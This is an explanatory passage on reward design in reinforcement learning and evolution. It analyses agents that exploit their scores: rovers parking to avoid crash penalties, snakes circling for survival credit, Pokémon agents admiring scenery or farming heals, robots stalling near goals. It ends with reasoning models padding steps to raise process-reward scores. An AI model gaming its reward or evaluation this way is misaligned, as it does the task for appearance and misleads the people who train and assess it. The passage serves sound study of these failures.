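where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The quantity that costs points in walking therefore helps the robot earn them in jumping. The jumping controllers have penalties of their own, mainly for hard landings. The real robot made vertical jumps of up to 1 metre and forward jumps of up to 1.25 metres.

Sometimes a robot jumps because the score rewards it for arriving quickly, even when a slower movement would be safer. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to get onto platforms up to 0.8 metres high, which is more than the length of its legs. They penalised its distance from the goal at every step, so it scored better by getting there fast. With strong penalties for impact and effort, it couldn't succeed safely. When those penalties were much weaker, it reached the top by "full-body jumping", with impacts and torques too large for a real robot.

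Rewards for moving toward the platform, or for reducing the distance since the last step, didn't solve the problem either. The robot kept backing away from the edge and slowly approaching it again.

Wang and colleagues' solution resembles the furthest-point credit for the Sonic agents. At each step, the robot loses 1 point unless it has beaten its best progress so far in that trial. The size of the improvement doesn't matter, so a leap earns no more per step than a slow pull upward. The penalty on contact force could then be strong without working against a reward for speed. The robot learned to climb with its arms, torso and legs, and got onto real platforms in 44 of 45 attempts.

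## A rescue rover that learned only not to crash

Designers penalize crashes to protect a robot, but the robot can avoid the penalty by staying still. In *NEAT-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments*, Shrestha and Bhattarai (2025) evolved controllers for a simulated rover that searches burning buildings and disaster sites. In earlier trials without exploration credit, many controllers learned to avoid crashing but did not look for their goals. Results were much better once the score included explicit rewards for goals and exploration.

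### The rover's score

The rover has two driven wheels and a top speed of 1 metre per second. It worked in an eight-room building, a disaster area 100 metres across with four survivors, and an industrial site with five checkpoints. Each trial lasted up to about five minutes. The score was the sum of these terms:

| Event | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Visiting a target room for the first time | 1,000 |
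| Returning to the start after visiting every target room | 2,000 |
| Reaching a survivor | 1,000 |
| Reaching a checkpoint | 500 |
| Entering a new 5-metre square of the map | 10, up to a limit |
| Each second | −1 |
| Each metre driven | −0.5 |
| Entering a fire or toxic area | −300 |
| Hitting an obstacle | −500 |
| Getting stuck | −100, and the trial ends |

The rover counts as stuck if it moves less than half a metre in 5 seconds without reaching a goal. Shrestha and Bhattarai give some of the smaller values only as examples and don't state the limit on exploration credit.

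These values show why a rover might learn to do nothing. Of three rovers that find no survivors, one parks, and its trial ends after 5 seconds with a score of −105. Another drives at top speed for five minutes without hitting anything, and loses 300 points for time and 150 for distance. The third hits rubble after 20 seconds, which ends its trial at −530. Without exploration credit, parking scores best of the three.

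With exploration credit, the rover that keeps driving can enter about 60 new squares in straight lines. If the limit allows it, that adds 600 points and brings its score to 150. The margin is narrow because, at top speed, the rover earns 10 points for each new square but loses 7.5 for time and distance. Below about 0.67 metres per second, it loses more points than it gains by exploring.

### Was exploration credit the cure?

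The final controllers did about as well as agents trained on the same rewards with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning method. The simple rules in the last column were to go to the nearest unexplored room, to spiral outward, and to go to the nearest checkpoint.

| Setting | What counted as success | Evolved | SAC | Simple rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building | All target rooms visited, then back to the start | 92% | 90% | 60% |
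| Disaster area | At least three of four survivors found | 78% | 72% | 50% |
| Industrial site | All five checkpoints visited | 55% | 50% | 30% |

Further training with PPO raised the evolved controller's success at the industrial site to 70%.

Shrestha and Bhattarai then removed exploration credit in the disaster area. Evolution often got stuck on rovers that found one or two survivors, and success fell from 78% to about 50%. Too much exploration credit also caused problems. In one run, the rover passed near survivors without approaching them because it was earning credit for new squares.

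This comparison suggests that exploration credit helped the rovers search, but it doesn't reproduce the original problem, because the rovers without the credit still found survivors. The earlier rovers had reportedly done little but avoid crashes. The paper also doesn't report how many runs the comparison used, even though some runs in this setting needed 250 generations to produce a good controller and others needed more than 400.

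The earlier trials are also hard to interpret because their score may not have rewarded reaching goals or exploring. The improvement came after adding "explicit goal rewards and exploration incentives". If the earlier score gave nothing for reaching goals, avoiding crashes was the highest-scoring behaviour; otherwise, the search had failed to find the goals. Testing each kind of credit separately would have distinguished these explanations.

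*RLVP* (2026) tests the first possibility more clearly, in reinforcement learning. When agents received penalties but no reward for the outcome, their success fell to zero in every run. The paper calls this the "inaction trap" and recommends never using a penalty as the main learning signal.

### When surviving is worth more than arriving

The rover earned nothing for surviving, but avoiding a 500-point penalty has a similar effect to earning points for survival. The effect is easier to calculate when survival is rewarded directly. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for up to 1,000 steps, and reaching the goal adds 500 points but ends the trial. A controller that always reaches the goal at step 200 scores 200 + 500 = 700, while one that stands still scores 1,000.

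The robot gives up 800 steps of survival credit when it arrives, so arriving is the better choice only if the reward for reaching the goal is more than 800. The problem here is the score, and a better search would only settle on the standing-still strategy sooner.

A robot that is still learning needs a much larger prize. Suppose it reaches the goal in 30% of trials, at step 200, and crashes at step 100 in the rest. If the goal pays B, its average score is

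0.3 × (200 + B) + 0.7 × 100 = 130 + 0.3B

With a prize of 500, that is only 280. To beat standing still, B must exceed 870/0.3, or 2,900. For a success rate of p, the same calculation gives

B > 900/p − 100

| Success rate | Prize needed to beat standing still |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 800 |
| 30% | 2,900 |
| 10% | 8,900 |
| 1% | 89,900 |

Setting the prize at 1,000 therefore fixes the perfect controller's score, which is now 1,200. But evolution may still not find that controller, because the ones that might lead to it score less on average than one that stands still.

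Luck can help these controllers reproduce. With a prize of 1,000 and one trial per controller, the 30% controller scores 1,200 three times in ten. If the designer averages three trials to make the scores more reliable, that controller beats standing still only if it succeeds in all three, which happens 2.7% of the time.

### Snakes that circle instead of eating

Zipor's sprint lock did not stop the bots from circling, and the video game Snake has the same problem. The snake always moves, grows when it eats, and dies if it hits a wall or its own body. A short snake can survive indefinitely by circling in an empty part of the board.

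*Darwin's Snake*, hobbyist JeremySeq's log of evolving a Snake player, describes a version that took wide paths to the food to avoid running into itself, but then got stuck in a loop. A later version had a limit of 3,000 steps.

A more common fix is to limit how long a snake can go without eating. One project listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms scored snakes on both food and survival. Its designer expected that some might loop forever, so each snake started with 200 moves and gained 100 for each piece of food, up to a maximum of 500. The multiplayer game described in *Battlesnake Challenge* (2020) includes starvation in its rules. A snake starts with 100 health points, loses one per turn and returns to 100 when it eats.

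Białas (2019), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in Snake game*, used a score that would strongly reward circling without such a limit:

fitness = steps² × 2^apples

Suppose one snake circles without eating, while another eats three apples and hits a wall at step 60. If the only limit were 1,000 steps, the circling snake would score 1,000,000 and the snake that ate would score 28,800. Białas gave each snake 100 moves at the start and 100 more per apple, so the circling snake starves at step 100 with a score of 10,000. A snake that eats one apple and then circles until it starves scores 80,000. With this limit, a snake has to eat to keep earning credit for survival, much as the Khepera's battery made visits to the charger worthwhile.

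The move limit has to suit the board, because circling can also be the best way to play. In *Application of Genetic Programming to the "Snake Game"*, Ehlis evolved programs for a board of 220 squares, where a snake can eat all 211 pieces of food by repeating a loop that visits every square. Ehlis allowed 300 moves, slightly more than the size of the board, to stop snakes from wandering around a small area. The count must have restarted after each piece of food, since no snake could eat 211 pieces in 300 moves. With a limit of 100, a short snake following the full loop would starve before its next meal about half the time.

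In *Intelligent Snake Game*, a personal project that evolved snakes under a hunger limit, many snakes starved around generations 15 to 17. Later snakes ate more than 80 apples by looping continuously until they reached the next apple.

Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Autonomous Agents in Snake Game via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalized slow eating instead of ending the game. If a snake of length L ate nothing for 0.7L + 10 steps, rounded up, it lost 0.5/L points for each of those steps. The penalty shrank as the snake grew, because a long snake needs more room to manoeuvre. But a snake of length 3 had only 13 steps to eat, and opposite corners of the 12-by-12 board are 22 moves apart, so even a snake heading straight for its food could lose points. The researchers tested the penalty only together with their other changes, so its separate effect is unknown.

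If food is too hard to find, a snake may also learn only to survive, even though survival earns nothing. In *Curriculum Learning with Snake*, Lim expected this on large boards, where an untrained snake rarely meets food by chance. Snakes earned 10 points for food and lost 1 for dying. Lim began training with food on half the squares and let snakes survive half of their fatal mistakes, then reduced both as they improved. On 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 boards, several runs with this help reached the maximum score, and none did without it. On 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, the helped snakes did much worse at first, probably because the normal game had much less food than the one they had practised on.

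### The bonus for staying upright

Many simulated walking tasks have survival credit built in. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) gives the reward at each step for Humanoid-v1, a standard task with a human-shaped robot:

forward speed − 0.1‖a‖² − 0.0000005‖F‖² + C

Here a is the robot's action and F is the contact force, so the two middle terms penalize effort and impact. C is 5 when the centre of the body is between 1 and 2 metres high, and 0 otherwise.

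If we ignore the small penalties, a humanoid that walks at 1 metre per second earns 6 points per step, so it must stay up for more than 833 steps to beat the 5,000 points for standing still. If the bonus were 1, it would need more than 500 steps. With no bonus, any lunge forward would beat standing still. This fits the earlier finding that a two-legged walker fell forward with no bonus and stood still with a bonus of 5.

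The bonus also makes scores misleading. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania and colleagues point out that a humanoid can score more than 5,000 by standing until the end of the trial and then falling forward. Earlier researchers had counted 5,280 as success, so Mania and colleagues raised their threshold to 6,000. After they removed the bonus from training, their best controllers averaged more than 11,500 on the standard reward, which included the bonus.

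Besides discouraging early falls, the bonus helps to keep the total reward positive, which *HuMBLE* gives as a second reason for including it.

In *Learning to Locomote*, walkers that chose target joint angles got stuck standing more easily than walkers that chose forces, because one fixed set of angles can hold the body upright. Reda and colleagues started these walkers in a wider range of poses until they had learned a basic gait, then went back to the usual starting pose.

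Some recent tasks don't keep the bonus as *HuMBLE* does. *Hyper* (2024) uses standard walking tasks with the bonus, as well as versions without it that give 1 point only when the robot exceeds a certain speed. In the hurdle task of *HumanoidBench* (2024), the reward is a stability score multiplied by a speed score, which reaches its maximum at 5 metres per second, so the robot earns little for staying upright unless it also moves.

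### Three repairs compared

The example with the 500-point goal shows how three repairs differ. The designer can replace survival credit with a 1-point penalty per step, award survival credit only for steps that bring the robot closer to the goal than before, or give a successful robot credit for the steps it did not use. The table gives average scores, assuming that every robot that moves heads straight for the goal.

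| Controller | Original score | Cost per step | Survival credit only for progress | Unused time paid on success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always arrives at step 200 | 700 | 300 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Arrives in 30% of trials, otherwise crashes at step 100 | 280 | 20 | 280 | 520 |
| Stands still | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Always crashes at step 10 | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

If the robot earns points for unused time, it no longer loses survival credit by arriving. But the 30% controller still scores less than one that stands still, and would need a prize of more than 2,100 to outscore it, so the search would still favor standing still. Meliani and colleagues avoided this problem because their maze robots earned points for unused time but none for surviving.

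Giving survival credit only for progress ranks all four controllers correctly. Ending the trial when the robot stalls has much the same effect, because the credit stops too. But a robot that creeps toward the goal for 1,000 steps would earn 1,500, more than twice as much as one that goes there directly, so the designer should require a minimum amount of progress per step. A robot would also earn no survival credit during a necessary detour. Survival credit can depend on a condition other than progress. In a penalty-kick game in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, the defender earned its bonus for standing only while it was in front of the goal.

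The penalty per step also gives the right order here, but it can make crashing early advantageous. A controller that succeeds in only 10% of trials averages −60, while one that crashes at step 10 scores −10, so selection would favour the one that crashes.

A constant credit or penalty per step matters only because some trials end early. If every trial lasted 1,000 steps, it would change all scores equally. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this effect for an ideal agent that knows its environment and receives no reward after death. Such an agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are never positive. *DERAIL* (2020) turns this into two tests for learning algorithms. In both, an agent can move between two states until time runs out or end the trial immediately. It should keep moving when every reward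 is +1 and end the trial when every reward is −1.

Arza and colleagues' pendulum example showed the same danger with a stall cut-off. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) also reports the danger in a simulated pendulum, and suggests adding either a bonus for each step survived or a penalty for ending the trial.

A crash penalty has to be large enough to discourage the robot from crashing immediately, but small enough that trying still scores better than standing still. For the controller that succeeds in 10% of trials, any penalty between 500 and about 1,044 points works. For one that succeeds in 1%, the penalty would have to be both above 8,600 and below about 913, so no penalty works.

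*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) solves a similar problem with an agent that decides when to call a simulator. The agent loses 1 point per call, so it could earn the best possible score, zero, by never calling the simulator. To prevent this, the designers also subtract the unused part of the call budget, plus 1 point, whenever the agent fails.

For the robot, this gives every failure a score of −1,001, whether the robot crashes at step 10 or stands still for the whole trial. A controller that succeeds in just 1% of trials averages about −988 and beats both. But when no controller ever succeeds, they all score −1,001 and selection is random again.

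## Pokémon players paid to explore

The rescue rover earned a few points for each new square, on top of large rewards for finding survivors. In *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy, an agent has to rely much more on credit for new places, because the large rewards are hours apart. The player walks around a map of tiles, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to fight, and must beat eight gym leaders before the final battles.

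Peter Whidden, a software engineer in Seattle, trained agents to play Pokémon by reinforcement learning and described them in a video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They beat the first gym leader. Along the way, some agents stood beside a pond instead of exploring, and others stopped entering the building where players heal their Pokémon.

### Errands and detours

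*The Environment*, an account of a later project to train an agent to play the whole game, describes what a player has to do. Near the start, the player walks from Pallet Town to Viridian City, collects a parcel and carries it back. Later, a guard in one city won't let the player through until given a drink from a shop in another. The last of the eight gyms is also in Viridian City. An agent scored on how close it is to that gym would earn nearly all the credit within minutes, then lose it when it left the city.

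A designer could instead reward players for getting closer to the next errand, much as Woolley and Stanley used waypoints in their maze. But the designer would have to list every errand in order, which isn't necessary when players are rewarded for reaching new places.

But the score gives the agent no reason to return to places it has already seen, which it must do to deliver the parcel to Pallet Town. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* reports that Whidden's early agents had trouble with this errand, so he started every game after the delivery. HyScaler attributes the trouble to the agents' inability to read the game's dialogue, but the score probably contributed too.

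### Levels lost in storage

Each trial covered two hours of game time, which the emulator ran in about six minutes, and Whidden ran 40 trials at once. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agents played for 50,000 hours in total. At two hours each, that is 25,000 trials. The agents got deep into Mt. Moon, the cave after the first gym, but didn't make it out the other side.

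Whidden first gave the agents credit for new screens, those whose pixels differed noticeably from earlier ones. The agents ran away from every battle, since fighting doesn't lead anywhere new. He then added credit for the combined levels of the Pokémon in the party, the group of up to six that the player carries. A Pokémon's level rises as it wins battles.

This made the agents fight, but it also kept them out of the Pokémon Center, where players heal their party. The building has a computer for storing Pokémon, and an agent pressing buttons more or less at random put some of its Pokémon into storage, which lowered the party's total level. In a party with levels 15, 6 and 4, storing the strongest Pokémon cuts the total from 25 to 10, although the player still owns it and can take it out again. Whidden says a single such loss made the agent avoid the building in all later games.

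This looks like a failure of search. Healing the party and leaving the computer alone would not have lowered the reward and would have helped in later battles, but an agent that never enters a Pokémon Center can't learn that. GamesRadar reports that the agents didn't heal until Whidden changed the rewards again. If the agents had earned credit only when the party beat its highest total so far, like the furthest-point credit for Sonic, storing a Pokémon would not have reduced their reward.

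The level credit also had a less harmful side effect. A salesman near Mt. Moon offers a Magikarp, a notoriously weak Pokémon, at a high price. The agents bought it more than 10,000 times because it immediately adds five levels to the party, and the score measured levels rather than how well the party could fight.

### Moving scenery and the noisy television

The agents beside the pond were doing what the score rewarded. Pallet Town has animated water and grass, and people who pace back and forth, so the screen keeps changing even when the player stands still. Whidden says that under the score he had written, "admiring the scenery is more rewarding than exploring the rest of the world".

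Counting each screen only once doesn't prevent this, because small changes combine. If the water and grass together have 8 animation frames and two people can each stand on any of 20 tiles, the agent can see 8 × 20 × 20 = 3,200 different screens from one spot. 80 Level's *AI Learns to Play Pokemon Red* says that the rules had to change, but not how. A designer can require a larger difference before a screen counts as new, but then a new corridor that looks much like the last one might not count.

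Researchers had known about this kind of problem since the early 1990s. Some reinforcement-learning agents have a model that predicts what they will observe next, and they earn credit in proportion to its error. In a corridor, the error shrinks as the model learns, so the agent moves on. In the noisy-TV problem, an agent can keep earning credit by watching a television that shows random noise, because the model can never learn to predict it.

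In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television on a wall in a simulated maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. The agent could then produce surprises at any time, and it learned to reach the end of the maze much more slowly. Its predictions used features designed to ignore anything it could not influence. Those features would have filtered out ordinary noise, but the extra action put the noise under the agent's influence.

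*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes attempts to fix the problem. The earliest rewarded agents for reducing their prediction error instead of for the error itself, so that noise, which never gets easier to predict, earned no reward. Counting visits to each state also reliably kept agents away from the television in small grid worlds. In larger worlds, an agent may rarely see exactly the same state twice, so researchers estimate the counts from how similar a new observation is to earlier ones.

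### Screens, places and visit counts

Whidden later changed his public code, *PokemonRedExperiments* (posted as PWhiddy), to give credit for new map coordinates instead of comparing screens. Rippling water changes the screen but not the player's coordinates, so it no longer earned credit. The new version trained faster and reached Cerulean City, beyond Mt. Moon, though Whidden made other changes at the same time.

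All these kinds of credit depend on what a single agent encounters as it plays, whereas novelty search compares whole behaviours across a population. The table shows what an agent would earn by walking around the same loop of 8 tiles if the first visit to a tile is worth 1 point.

| Credit for | Lap 1 | Lap 2 | Lap 10 | Total for 100 laps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New screens, if something in view always changes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 800 |
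| New coordinates, once each | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Every visit, with 1/√n points for the nth | 8 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 149 |
| Every visit, with 1/n points for the nth | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 41 |

With either discounted count, an agent that circles keeps adding to its total, but ever more slowly, and walking onto new tiles always earns more. Credit for old tiles also rewards necessary backtracking. An agent carrying the parcel home would earn half a point per tile at 1/n on its second pass, but nothing if each coordinate counted only once.

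How long the record of visited places lasts also matters. If it restarts with each trial, the agent gets its 8 points for the first lap every time. If it lasts for the whole of training, there is eventually little credit left anywhere. *The Environment* treated an entire playthrough as one trial but cleared the record from time to time, so the agent could earn credit again for returning to an old town. An agent going in circles could also earn credit again for one lap after each clearing.

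### Too little exploration credit and too much

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, measured what each kind of credit did. Whidden was one of the authors. Their agents also started after the parcel errand, normally with Squirtle, a water Pokémon that has an advantage over the first gym leader. They earned:

- 2 points for each event, such as beating a trainer or completing a step of the story
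- 0.005 points for each map coordinate they had not yet visited in that trial
- 2.5 points times the fraction of a Pokémon's health restored, added up over the party
- 0.5 points per level until the party's levels add up to 22, then 0.125 per level

An event therefore earned as much reward as 400 new tiles. Each trial started with 10,240 button presses, and every event added 2,048 more. Pleines and colleagues trained the agents with PPO on 32 games at once. Each run took about 36 hours, and they repeated each experiment five times. They compared the agents' play with 30 games played by skilled humans.

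| Player | Coordinates visited | Beat the first gym | Reached Cerulean City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No credit for new coordinates | 35 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.005 points each | 4,275 | 99% | 85% |
| 0.05 points each | 3,284 | 4% | 0% |
| Skilled humans | 1,997 | 100% | 100% |

The agent hardly left its starting area without exploration credit. When given ten times the usual amount, it avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general risk of exploration rewards, which an agent may pursue at the expense of playing the game properly.

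Yet the agent with ten times the credit also visited fewer places than the ordinary one. The road onward is closed until the player beats the first gym leader, and the ordinary agent completed about 35 more events, which gave it over 70,000 extra steps. If we score both agents at 0.05 points per coordinate, the ordinary agent gets about 50 points more for exploring and 70 more for events. So even with the larger credit, avoiding battles was not the best behaviour over a whole game, and the search failed to find the better behaviour.

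Discounting probably contributed. Pleines and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.997, which makes a reward 1,000 steps away worth 5% of an immediate one. The ordinary agent took more than 5,000 steps to beat the first gym, so rewards for exploring beyond it were worth almost nothing compared with those for new tiles nearby. When the agents could choose their first Pokémon, they consistently took Charmander, which is weak against the first gym leader but stood a step or two closer than the others.

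Human players visited fewer than half as many places as the ordinary agent but got further. The agent beat the second gym in 27% of games and never finished all the tasks around Cerulean City. None of the agents reached the third gym, because a tree blocks the way. To remove it, the player has to obtain an item, use it to teach a Pokémon to cut, and then select the move from a menu. An agent doesn't learn these steps by walking over new tiles.

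### Healing the same wound again

The healing credit had the same flaw as the bicycle's original reward. An agent gained points when its Pokémon recovered health but lost none when they were hurt. Agents that started with Bulbasaur fought wild Zubats in Mt. Moon. Bulbasaur and Zubat each have a move that drains health from the opponent, so the battles were almost endless. These agents healed 399 times per game on average, compared with 13 for the ordinary agent, and none reached Cerulean City. When Pleines and colleagues removed the healing credit, 26% did.

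Agents that started with Squirtle did worse without it. They almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, and their success rate at the second gym fell from 27% to 7%. A player whose whole party faints restarts at the last Center they visited, or at home in Pallet Town if they haven't visited one, so these agents had to walk the whole way back.

Subtracting points for lost health would remove the net gain from these battles. But agents would then lose points in nearly every fight and regain them only by healing later, so one that had not yet learned to heal might learn to avoid fighting.

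### Charging for return visits

A designer can subtract points for returning to old places instead of giving less credit for them. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents on three early tasks: leaving the house, reaching tall grass and winning the first battle. In preliminary experiments, agents paced between two tiles because every movement earned a little credit.

Mudireddy and Patibandla added a small penalty once the agent had visited a tile more than three times, and a larger one after five visits. They also penalised repeated button patterns and returns to recent positions. Harsh penalties made training collapse, so they settled on values between 0.02 and 0.2 points. The share of trials with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%.

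That figure mostly confirms that the agents responded to the penalties, because it counts nearly the same behavior, such as visiting a tile more than ten times or repeating button patterns. Mudireddy and Patibandla don't report how often the agents completed their tasks without the penalties. They also kept the reward that caused the pacing, which gave 0.2 points for each tile the agent moved, whether or not the tile was new. A penalty of 0.2 only cancels that reward. Removing it would have been simpler, since first visits already earned separate points.

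They had clearer success with an extra input, a map of the tiles the agent has already visited. Over 300,000 training steps per version, agents with this map visited an average of 48 different positions per trial, compared with 34 without it. Pleines and colleagues gave their agents a similar map. Such a map serves the same purpose as telling a Sonic agent the furthest point it has reached.

### Players that finish the game

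The agent from *The Environment* can beat the whole game with help from scripts that supply unlimited money, throw away surplus items and solve the boulder puzzles. *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, from the same project, reports wins with any one of these scripts switched off, but no stable run with all of them off. The designers found exploration credit powerful but hard to tune. They still needed extra rewards for entering particular areas, the addition they liked least.

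The designers also changed the search. In *The Swarm*, whenever one agent completed a required objective, every other agent loaded that agent's saved game and continued from there, so a single lucky success at a hard objective could move the whole group forward. The designers warn that such agents may not cope with different situations, and they restart the process from the beginning after each win.

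Language models have also finished Pokémon games, but without being trained with rewards for new tiles or levels. *On getting unstuck* describes how Anthropic's Claude beat *Pokémon Red* in 2026, after more than a year of attempts by successive models, and notes that Google's Gemini had beaten *Pokémon Blue* the year before. Both had tools built around them, such as a way to save screenshots. Those tools don't account for all of Claude's progress. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, the developers had recently removed some of the help, including a second copy of Claude that reviewed the player's actions and tried to keep it from getting stuck.

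## Robots and language-model agents scored by estimated progress

The Pokémon agents earned credit for things their designers could read directly from the game, such as map coordinates and levels. Many tasks have no such numbers. For example, there is no obvious way to measure how close a half-folded shirt is to being folded. Since about 2024, researchers have increasingly trained models to estimate from images or text how much of a task is done, and used the estimate as the reward.

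A reward based on estimated progress can fail in two ways. The estimate may be wrong, or the designer may turn a correct estimate into a reward that the agent can collect by waiting or repeating actions. The second problem is easiest to see in a task where progress doesn't have to be estimated.

### Television menus with exact distances

In *TVWorld*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to operate a television by remote control. Each key press moves a highlight or opens another page. They mapped the menus as a graph by recording which screen each key press led to. The television used for training had 282 screens, counting each position of the highlight separately.

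They defined the distance from a screen to the target as the average number of random key presses needed to get there. If h(u) is the distance from screen u, then h is 0 at the target, and everywhere else

h(u) = 1 + average of h over the screens that the keys lead to

That average is therefore h(u) − 1, so at least one key must lead to a screen with a lower distance. An agent that always presses such a key can't get stuck, whereas a maze robot that follows straight-line distance can.

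A key press earned 1 point if it reduced the distance, 0.2 if it left the distance unchanged and 0 if it increased it. Ma and colleagues prepared sequences of screens in advance. For each situation in a sequence, the model proposed eight responses, and they scored the key press in each after a single step. They trained the model with GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), which makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average. They did not add up the rewards over a live trial.

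Circling therefore earned the model nothing, and it could do well only by choosing the best key on each screen. If the rewards were instead summed over a trial of up to 50 key presses, with the target 8 presses away, going straight there would earn 8 points, pressing a key that does nothing would earn 10, and moving back and forth would earn 25. Wang and colleagues, who trained the climbing humanoid, warn that a reward for improving on the previous step "can be gamed by oscillating backward and forward".

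The untrained model did get stuck, because it kept pressing keys that had no effect. Ma and colleagues therefore wrote training examples in which a key press changes nothing, and the next response points this out and tries a different key. They also changed the reward in these situations:

| Next key press | Ordinary reward | Reward after a dead key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gets closer | 1 | 1 |
| Different key, same distance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
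| Moves away | 0 | 0.1 |
| Same dead key again | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the ordinary reward, pressing the dead key again was better than moving away.

Before reinforcement learning, adding the examples raised success on tasks with written instructions from 42.4% to 46.4%. The evidence for the special rewards, which included a similar change for detours, is weaker. With them, success on the same kind of task rose from 64.0% to 67.2%, but three runs of the finished method scored 67.2%, 64.0% and 70.8%, so the difference could be chance. Training as a whole had a clear effect, raising overall success on another make of television from 20.0% to 68.3%.

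### Estimating progress from images

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a robot's camera can record similar images at different stages of a task, because progress also depends on what happened earlier. For example, a cup on the counter may be waiting to be washed or already clean. The models they survey score the current state or the change between two states, rank several states, or generate a program that calculates the reward. Many learn from successful demonstrations, on the assumption that later images are closer to completion.

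*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a progress model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. Human annotators marked where each subtask ended. The researchers took the same number of images from each subtask and labelled each image with its position in the sequence. In a task with four subtasks, finishing each one therefore adds 25% to progress, however long it takes.

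The model receives images of the start, the goal, and the scene before and after a movement. It predicts an improvement as a share of the progress still to be made, and a setback as a share of the progress already made. Going from 60% to 80% complete is an improvement of 50%, because it covers half of the remaining 40 points. Going back to 60% is a setback of 25%, because it loses a quarter of the 80 points achieved.

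If these percentages were used directly as rewards, every such loop would earn a net 25%. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues first convert the percentages back into progress on a scale from 0 to 1, so the loop gains 0.2 and loses 0.2.

### Why a robot may stop just short of the goal

The simplest reward is the change in estimated progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). It leaves out the discount factor γ, as did the posture credit that Jeon and colleagues gave their running robots, so every step spent in a state with high progress earns a little extra. Tan and colleagues warn that a robot can therefore do well by reaching a state that looks advanced and staying there. If finishing were certain, it would still be better than waiting, because progress would rise to 1, but waiting can be better when finishing is risky.

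Suppose a robot holds a plug just above a socket, at a progress of 0.9. Inserting the plug would gain 0.1. If the robot fails, it drops the plug, progress falls to 0.2 and it can't recover. Ignoring discounting, an attempt that succeeds with probability p earns on average

0.1p − 0.7(1 − p) = 0.8p − 0.7

Waiting earns 0, so the robot should try only if it expects to succeed more than 87.5% of the time.

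Tan and colleagues' repaired reward is

r = r_gold + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r_gold is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, so they don't affect which behaviour is best. Only r_gold does, and a robot that waits forever never receives it. Any chance of inserting the plug now makes trying the better choice.

On three real tasks, the full system succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without the potential-based reward, success fell to 41.3%, and the robots settled in states that were nearly good enough. The two formulas differ in both r_gold and the factor γ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Adding γ alone could not have been enough, because without r_gold every behaviour would have had the same value.

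Across eight real tasks, the system reached a success rate of 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for robots rewarded only for completion. Those robots also used a different learning method, which may explain part of the gap. In simulation, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but rewarding estimated progress reduced the trials needed to reach 80% of the final success rate from 560 to 395.

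### Wrong estimates and wrong payouts

Potential-based shaping corrects how progress is rewarded, but it does not make the progress estimate more accurate. For example, two robots have to put a cup on a shelf, and both start with a progress score of 0.4. Lifting the cup raises the score to 0.7. The first robot lifts the cup and puts it down five times, and the model estimates its progress correctly. The second robot holds the cup in front of the shelf for ten steps, but the cup appears to be on the shelf from the camera's angle, so the model estimates its progress at 0.97.

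| What the designer pays for | Repeated lifting, correct estimate | Holding the cup, wrong estimate | Holding the cup, if the estimate were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress held at each step | 5.5 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Increases only | 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| Increases minus decreases | 0 | 0.57 | 0.3 |

Paying for increases minus decreases removes the profit from repeated lifting. But all three rules overpay the second robot.

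Tan and colleagues deal with wrong estimates separately. They adapt the model to each new task with one human demonstration. Without this step, success on the three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 63.2%. They also average three estimates of progress: one built up step by step, one measured from the start and one measured back from the goal. Using only one of the three gave success rates of 62.5% to 70.0%. An optional check compares the estimates from the start and the goal. If they disagree strongly, the robot is probably in an unfamiliar situation, and the system mostly keeps its previous estimate.

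A wrong estimate used only as a potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Tan and colleagues' system also uses the estimate to decide when the task is complete. The robot receives r_gold once estimated progress reaches 0.95, so that it can practise without constant human supervision. The second robot would therefore get the full reward for completion with the cup still in its hand. Shaping would not correct this mistake, because it doesn't change which behaviour is best under that reward.

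*Event2Reward* (2026) instead takes the reward for completion from the environment and uses its progress model only for shaping. It sets the potential to zero when a trial ends in a terminal state, as Grześ recommended. The paper stresses that progress estimates must fall when a robot undoes its work, because otherwise the robot can earn credit for an action that loses progress.

### Reasoning models that stopped solving problems

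Language models that solve mathematics problems write out their reasoning in steps. A process reward model scores each step, usually by how likely it is to be correct. If the training method adds up these scores, a model can raise its total by writing more steps.

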